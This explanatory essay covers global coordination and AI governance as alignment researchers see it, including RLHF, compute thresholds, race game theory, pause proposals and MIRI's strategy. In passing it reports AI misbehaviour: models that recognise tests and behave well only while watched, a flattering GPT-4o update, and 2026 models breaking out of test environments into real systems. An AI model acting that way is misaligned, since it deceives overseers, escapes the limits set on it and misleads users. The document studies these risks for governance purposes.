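# Global coordination and AI governance in the work of alignment researchers

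## Alignment research, frontier AI and what coordination means

AI alignment research aims to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. In their everyday technical work, researchers devise training methods, test models for faults and try to understand what happens inside them. Some also work on the political problem of how companies and governments might agree on the way they build frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a request for the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier development. The 1,386 company employees who signed it included Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Jan Leike and Chris Olah of Anthropic.

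Alignment methods and AI models improve at different rates, and nothing in the science makes the rates match. The gap could widen if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, with each advance speeding up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many of them expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but researchers keep to the narrower sense.

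### A training method and the failure behind it

After its first stage of training, a language model only predicts likely text. If someone asks it how to treat a burn, it may continue with three more questions about burns, as a web forum might, or with a confident folk remedy. For the same reason, it may answer a request for a poison recipe by giving one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method for preventing this. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores two points higher than B, raters would choose A about 88% of the time. Finally, the developers train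 the language model through many rounds of trial and error to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The weak point is the reward model, which captures what raters approve of, and that can differ from what serves them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company traced the fault partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users could notice that failure, but alignment researchers worry more about failures that raters cannot notice, either because the work is too hard to check or because the model recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects both problems to grow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he predicts that the main current methods of auditing alignment will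 degrade further as models improve, and that models will more often be aware that they are being evaluated or trained.

### How companies make a frontier model

Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that frontier AI companies use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance. They measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, and reaches perhaps 40% of that rate in a real training run. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to complete 10^26 FLOP.

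Most of the early computation goes into pretraining. The developers feed the model an enormous body of text and code and adjust its internal numbers until it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.30. The pretraining loss, which some researchers call log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in a test text.

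OpenAI puts the loss of its 2022 model GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's typical confidence in the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. Those percentages are close and give little sense of how far apart the models are in practice. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up in early 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures are not directly comparable with another company's.

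Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. Developers give the model tasks, often with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and strengthen whatever behaviour led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes this as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of the training that makes a model more capable therefore happens in the same stage, and with related techniques, as much of the training meant to make it behave well.

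Pretraining loss does not capture capability gains from later training stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, a gap that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly infers that most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from later stages, because the two models were released almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a consistent pattern across the industry. It dates a near-doubling in the pace of frontier progress to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing alone does not establish the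 cause.

Lawmakers mostly chose to watch training computation instead. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule bans, licenses or monitors a run. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is by default considered to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The 30,000 chips described above would pass that threshold in about ten days. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26. Such rules largely rest on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed this about lawmaking in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China.

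Reinforcement learning and algorithmic progress both weaken that assumption. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets a given amount of computation produce a more capable model. According to company statements collected by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered them.

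Even so, few organisations can do this work. At roughly $30,000 per chip, 30,000 H100s cost $900 million, excluding buildings and electricity, and a company needs many more chips for the experiments that precede a large run. It also needs researchers who know unpublished methods. Nearly all the companies with these resources are American or Chinese. The leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The supply chain involves more countries, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The small number of companies makes coordination easier, because an agreement among a dozen parties could cover most of the frontier, though algorithmic progress reduces this advantage by lowering the number of chips a newcomer needs.

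### Who would coordinate with whom

Companies can agree among themselves. This is the quickest route, and the people negotiating understand the technology. But a pledge binds only the companies that make it, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. A pledge between companies can also be little more than "morally binding", the phrase Trump used for the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

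A legislature can bind companies within its borders that would never sign a pledge, and courts can enforce its laws with fines. Those laws have little effect on laboratories abroad, which is why opponents of strict national rules often bring up foreign rivals.

Agreements between states can cover those rivals. No higher authority compels states to comply, so these agreements depend heavily on verification, the methods each party uses to check that the others are complying. A state that doubts the checks has reason to fear breakout, in which another party resumes restricted development, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage.

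Most serious proposals combine the levels. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a plan in September 2026 that covers all of them. As Huamani (2026) summarised it in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. The US and other democratic governments would regulate the companies and help them coordinate. Democracies would then seek terms with authoritarian governments, especially China. The obstacles also correspond to the levels. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists them as competition, the reluctance of the US government and geopolitics.

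### What they would coordinate

Information is the least demanding thing for companies to share. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's twelve days later. Neither company gave up any freedom to build what it liked. But competitors can tell from the figures where a company stands, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI had hesitated for that reason.

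Standards govern how developers build and test a model. They don't set the pace of development, though they can slow a company down as a side effect, because tests take time. For example, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do about them.

In pacing, the parties deliberately slow frontier progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Pachocki proposes a form of pacing in which developers would commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

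A halt stops training and research that would advance frontier capabilities until agreed conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) page lists a related 2025 statement whose signatories want a narrower halt, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only with strong public support and after broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably.

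In practice, pacing can become a halt, because a company that reaches one of Pachocki's limits before the milestone has to stop there for as long as the research takes. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, would reverse the order, stopping all training until the parties agree on rules.

The 2023 pause letter combined a temporary stop with lasting standards, and a pledge between companies with a threat of law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, dated it 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If the companies did not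 act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The Decoder reported that the signatories included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers. The total eventually passed 31,000.

No frontier company paused, and the letter was unclear about exactly what a pause would have stopped. The letter referred to systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, described the target as models "larger than GPT-4" and added that the institute did not want a ban on all AI research. A smaller model built with better methods can be more powerful than a larger one, so the two tests are different. OpenAI also had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

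In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and many other researchers. The statement proposed no measures, which helps to explain why people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

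### Outline of events

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- **November 2023:** The United States, China and other governments sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the call to prohibit superintelligence.
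- **November 2025:** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.
- **July 2026:** Employees of frontier companies ask for tools to pace development.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for a coordinated slowdown.
- **September 2026:** The United States and China agree to hold a dialogue on AI.
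- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **22 November 2026:** Pachocki publishes OpenAI's loss figures and proposes common limits.
- **4 December 2026:** Kaplan publishes Anthropic's loss curve and weighs the drawbacks of limits based on loss.

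## Why solving alignment may not be enough

Alignment researchers who also work on agreements between developers give four main arguments for doing so. Developers may not use a safe method if it slows them down. The research may need more time than competition allows. AI systems that each obey their owners could still fight one another, or together leave people with no control over events. And agreements need people who understand the technology to design and check them. Only the argument about time depends on alignment being hard, so someone who expects researchers to solve the problem soon could still accept the other three.

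### A safe method may go unused

Precautions take up researchers' time or computation, delay a release, or weaken the product. A developer that adopts them falls behind rivals that don't. If developers fear falling behind more than they fear an accident, they will skimp on precautions, and a safe method will have little effect on what they build.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made this argument in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners" on safety. Dafoe thinks competitors are under the same pressure to give up other things people value, such as privacy or relative equality, when doing so gives them an advantage. He calls the result value erosion. He argues that governance can partly substitute for technical work, because weaker competition lowers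 the burden on safety research. Technical work can also ease the burden on governance, because competition does less harm when using a safety method puts developers at less of a disadvantage.

Some people inside AI companies have described the pressure to compete. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He also said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, also cited fear of less responsible competitors, along with commercial pressure.

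Coxon is not a neutral witness, since he wants researchers to press for different conditions. The companies' conduct that summer was mixed. Both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released.

Executives at both companies dispute that safety and capability conflict at all. They say more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. That may be true of some training methods, but a company that tests a finished model for another three months is still at a disadvantage if a rival releases its own in the meantime.

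### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

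A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is about seε/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams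 choose complete safety. When every team chooses this level of safety, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Knowledge changes the incentives. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak. If every team knows every capability, the leader looks at the gap Δ between itself and the runner-up and takes just enough precautions to stay ahead, which works out at s = Δ/e. A narrow lead therefore means little safety. With μ set at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

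| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams, more teams and more knowledge of rivals all tend to raise the risk. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. When enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

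The result about knowledge complicates the case for more disclosure by companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's publication of their loss figures in late 2026. But the teams in the model choose their precautions separately and cannot make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements harder to reach. They suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims, and they raise the possibility of agreements that move teams away from the equilibrium. The percentages have no empirical basis, since nobody has measured e or μ for the real industry, so the model is useful for the direction of each effect and the reason for it.

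### Two developers and what they believe

A simpler example shows what could change the outcome. Two developers each decide whether to be careful or to race. Winning is worth 20, and each loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, that developer has a 90% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 1% if both are careful, 5% if one races and 10% if both do.

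If both developers are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 9. If only one races, it can expect 18 − 5 = 13 and its careful rival 2 − 5 = −3. If both race, each can expect 10 − 10 = 0.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets −3, B gets 13 |
| **A races** | A gets 13, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing (13 beats 9, and 0 beats −3), and B is in the same position. They both race and get nothing, although both could have had 9 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. One way out is to enforce a guaranteed penalty of more than 4 for racing, which would make care the better choice for both.

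If the catastrophe instead causes a loss of 1,000 and nothing else changes, two careful developers get 0 each, two racers get −90 each, and a lone racer gets −32 while its careful rival gets −48. Each developer then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so neither needs a penalty to choose care. With these odds, the same holds for any loss above 200.

Developers act on what they believe about the danger, so shared belief can matter as much as enforcement. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 but both developers think catastrophe is ten times less likely than it is, they calculate the same payoffs as in the table, and they race. Persuading only one of them of the true risk is not enough, because the other still races. The persuaded developer stays careful, since its expected payoff is −48 rather than −90, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%.

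In other cases, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 300 and a second racer adds less danger, so that the chance of catastrophe is 7% when both race. If both developers are careful, each gets 7, while a developer that races alone gets 3. But a developer facing a racer gets −13 by being careful and −11 by racing. Each will therefore be careful if it trusts the other to be careful. In this kind of game, called a stag hunt, verification helps by reassuring each developer that the other is being careful, even if there is no penalty for racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when certain payoff conditions hold, and notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between states as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

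The example treats a catastrophe as equally likely whichever developer races alone, but in practice it matters a great deal whether a developer believes its own racing adds to the danger. Suppose A thinks it doesn't, so that the chance of catastrophe stays at 1%. Even if a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, A then expects 18 − 10 = 8 from racing alone, against 0 from care. This resembles the reasoning that Coxon attributed to Anthropic. It may also explain why companies keep racing even though, as Marks said in the thread Nolan quoted, AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and more senior employees are more concerned. If Marks is right, the belief that AI could be catastrophic is already common among company leaders and has not stopped the race. To stop, they would also have to believe that their own racing adds to the danger.

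### Research may need longer than the race allows

Even if every developer adopted every safety method it had, whatever the sacrifice, there would still be a problem if none of them worked for superintelligence. Nobody knows how long it would take to find a method that does, and competition between developers largely determines how much time there is to look. A developer that waits on its own lets a rival build superintelligence first, so its waiting adds little time. Only a delay that covers all the leading developers would add much.

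Several of the people doing this research say they have no such method. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company has no plan so far for aligning superintelligence and may not be on course to find one. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These are researchers' judgements, and nobody can measure the probability Hubinger estimated. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

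OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. If they do, counting years may be a poor way to measure research time, because a great deal of research might fit into a few months. Pachocki shares this hope but still favours both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. The two positions are compatible, because if AI systems can be useful to alignment research before they become too dangerous to rely on, a slower pace gives researchers more time to use them. How much time the research needs, and whether a slowdown would provide it, remain in dispute.

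### Obedient systems can still do collective harm

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine causes it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies and then replaces the managers. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade more and more with each other, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realize that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

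In one variation on Critch's story, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure to produce leads there whoever carries out the steps. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and gives the race to the bottom on safety as a real example. If one company holds to its standards, it falls behind and another takes its place. Critch therefore wants both to give each system strong preferences against pushing people aside, which is roughly what alignment research tries to do, and to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

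One objection is that the owners of these companies want to stay alive, and a system that was really aligned with them would stop when they told it to. The stories do seem to include some misalignment, since the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody fully understands. But a weaker form of the argument still holds. An owner could see where things were heading and carry on, because stopping alone would only hand the business to a competitor. Dafoe's example of this kind of structural risk is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, though no one person or group could have prevented them by acting differently.

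The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, worries more about conflict. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) discusses bargaining failure, in which the parties end up much worse off than under an agreement they could have made. Both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis were "aligned" with human values in the broad sense that they would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they still came close to it. Torges argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding it.

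Cooperation can fail partly because several agreements may be acceptable and each side may prefer a different one. For example, two friends may want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists, they both go alone. In a conflict over weapons or territory, one side may make a final offer that the other rejects because it has committed to refusing unfair offers so that nobody can exploit it. Both sides can be intelligent and still disagree about which division is fair. They may also start from different beliefs, so one may make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff.

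These differences are more likely between systems trained by separate developers. Torges draws an analogy with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. The finding suggests that people learn different ideas of a fair offer from their upbringing. It is only loosely relevant to AI systems, and Torges sees only weak evidence that people from different cultures bargain badly with each other.

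If AI systems were left to choose between possible agreements themselves, they would first have to bargain over the rule for choosing, because any rule favours somebody. Present-day developers may find it easier to agree, because they can't yet tell which arrangement would favour them and they know that all of them would lose from a conflict. They could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system jointly. *CLR’s Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a later paper also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers AI systems that can bind themselves to promises. Such systems could promise to cooperate on condition that the other side has made the same promise, but they could also bind themselves to incompatible demands. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes such commitment problems among seven factors that increase the risk from interacting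 systems.

To keep their AI systems from bargaining badly with each other, developers would need to agree on how they train the systems, or on whether to build separate ones at all. An agreement that only slowed development would not be enough, because developers could take an extra five years and still produce systems with this problem.

### An agreement needs people who understand the technology

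A treaty on AI has to define what it limits, and the definition has to keep up with what is dangerous. The treaty also needs inspectors who can tell whether a party is complying. Both the definition and the inspections depend on technical facts that change quickly. For example, the 10^26 FLOP threshold soon failed to cover most new Claude models. Diplomats don't usually know these facts, and they can't learn them in the middle of a crisis.

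Dafoe supports this with the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped scientists such as Leo Szilard see, before the weapons existed, that the world would need to control them. The most serious plan for international control, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, depended on the technical ability of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts must be ready before the opportunity comes and need the trust of those with power "in the room". He expects any detailed blueprint written years ahead to fail, and guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in things other than its written results, such as the expertise and connections people build while doing it.

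The nuclear example also shows that expertise can do little without political will, since the attempt at international control failed. Alignment researchers also have only some of the skills an agreement needs. Someone who knows how models behave in training can say what a limit would miss, but checking how a country uses its chips mostly requires expertise in hardware, security and inspection.

A few researchers have begun this work. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the Berkeley non-profit behind the 2025 draft agreement, first asked whether anyone could monitor the chips that matter for frontier AI. The team next wanted to work out which laws would require tamper-proof checks on how chips are used (MIRI, 2025). One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke on verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board.

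### How MIRI moved from research to governance

MIRI did mainly technical work for about two decades, and its reasons for changing course draw on several of these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It concentrated on the theoretical foundations of the problem from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed".

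MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and gave two main reasons. First, it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Second, it had become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. For example, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doomsday.

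MIRI's first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

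One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing in the same document that research was the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term and that substantial regulation was unlikely within one to three years. This person wanted MIRI to develop safety standards, work out how regulators could measure compliance with them, and make evidence-based arguments to government advisers and to decision-makers at AI laboratories. They accepted that governance needs technical skill, but reached the opposite conclusion about where MIRI should put its effort.

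MIRI's history is better evidence about its own research than about alignment in general. Its programmes differed a good deal from AI companies' current work on training and testing models, and the failure of one approach doesn't show that others will fail. Researchers who expect more from the companies' methods have less reason to leave technical work as MIRI did, though a race could still prevent those methods from being used.

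MIRI has kept its new focus. For 2026 it projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It said it still supported a small amount of alignment research. By October 2026 it was also compiling a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures showing willingness to cooperate on governing AI.

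## The case for technical work and a lead over rivals

A researcher can accept that a race to build AI is dangerous and still think MIRI was wrong to turn from research to treaties. Few people can do alignment research, and the cheaper and better their methods become, the less an agreement has to achieve. Another argument is that a careful developer or country that stays ahead can use its lead to make AI safe, while an agreement may restrain only the parties that keep their word.

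### Making the problem smaller

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In comments on Critch's 2021 essay, he agreed that humanity would handle almost any threat better if people could more often reach deals that benefit everyone. But he didn't think cooperation was itself the problem, because people always need it to solve some other problem, and they can either improve cooperation or work on that other problem directly. In Critch's stories, companies accept machines that serve people less faithfully because those machines compete better. Christiano thought good alignment methods would largely prevent the disasters in these stories, since companies would no longer have to choose between faithful machines and competitive ones.

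The alignment tax is researchers' term for the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making a system aligned. Reducing it can change the outcome of a race. In the earlier example of two developers, where winning was worth 20 and a catastrophe was worth −100, both raced because a lone racer had a 90% chance of winning. If researchers found a safety method with a lower tax, skipping it might give a lone racer only a 60% chance. With nothing else changed, a developer facing a careful rival would get 12 − 5 = 7 by racing and 9 by being careful. A developer facing a racer would get 0 by racing and 8 − 5 = 3 by being careful. Being careful is better in both cases, so both developers would choose it without a treaty or a penalty.

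The example assumes that a working method exists, which Hubinger and others doubt for superintelligence. It still shows why someone with a talent for alignment research might stay in the field. Governments already employ many diplomats and arms control specialists, few of whom could do an alignment researcher's work.

The forum user sammyboiz accepts that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, have an advantage in technical work. But sammyboiz argues in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* that they should still campaign for a pause or a treaty. Much alignment research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots better behaved and turned them into products that people would pay for. Outsiders can't study the best models properly, and a company may ignore a safeguard that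 slows it down. Safeguards that take less time would help only with the last problem.

A commenter on the post replied that alignment had turned out easier than people feared, since language models mostly did what users meant and showed no drive to survive. That reasonably described early chatbots, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, and in 2026 some frontier models broke out of their test environments. The commenter's more lasting point was that the difficulty of alignment affects what governance is useful. If alignment is hard, governments most need ways to delay AI, but if it is easy, they should worry more about criminals misusing AI and wars between states that have it.

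### How many people an agreement needs

In 2023 a governance researcher recommended that an average of eight people work full time over the next two years on agreements between the United States and China about large training runs. They would come from the roughly 100 people then working on AI governance for the sake of the long-term future, and would mostly develop proposals and watch for an opportunity. The researcher estimated that a serious push for an agreement would take 20 to 30 people.

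Those numbers weaken the objection about scarce talent, because most of these people would come from governance rather than alignment research. But some of the preparation needs technical people. The researcher was most enthusiastic about tools for monitoring how developers use chips, and also wanted experts in both countries to reach an informed consensus about the risk of misalignment.

The estimates of time support the sceptics more. The researcher thought an agreement would be out of reach until policymakers, and probably the public, in the United States or China became alarmed about extreme risks. If that happened in both countries and campaigners pushed hard, the researcher saw a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what kind of agreement they wanted. If they did, the chance of serious negotiations with China was 70%, or about 40% overall. These were personal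 judgements, as the researcher could find no good data on how often proposed agreements succeed.

To estimate how long negotiations would take, the researcher compared five groups of past agreements. The averages ranged from 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 to 9.4 years for nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries, with a weighted average of 4.5 years. Because frightened leaders might move faster, the researcher estimated four years for AI, with a likely range of two to eight. If superintelligence arrives in two or three years, an agreement that takes four will come too late, and the safety methods researchers have by then will matter a great deal.

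### Using a lead for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the strategic argument for a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. A developer only two months ahead of a rival would then have no margin for safety, he argued, while one with a two-year lead could use some of that time for extra alignment work. He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets far better and expected the government to eventually take charge of the work.

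He considered a treaty during the race fanciful. He thought any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Breaking the treaty and racing ahead would be too easy and too tempting. He preferred that the United States first build a clear lead and then offer China a deal, in which it would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to use it to attack.

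Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would rather accept the same bargain than keep competing.

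The worry that only honest parties will keep an agreement has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran an enormous secret germ weapons programme. But that treaty had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence about agreements with good verification.

A lead may not last. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to make them. It predicts that AI capabilities will spread even faster, because companies can copy or reverse-engineer digital technology. Amodei has argued the opposite, saying that since AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). If Amodei is right, a lead is worth more to the country that has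 it and gives rivals more reason to fear it.

### What a six-month lead buys

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put the United States roughly six months ahead of China in 2025. Suppose the lead is six months and safety work on the next, dangerous generation of models needs two years. If American developers pause to work only on safety, China catches up after six months, when they have done a quarter of that work. They can then keep waiting and let China build those models first, or resume development with 18 months of safety work undone.

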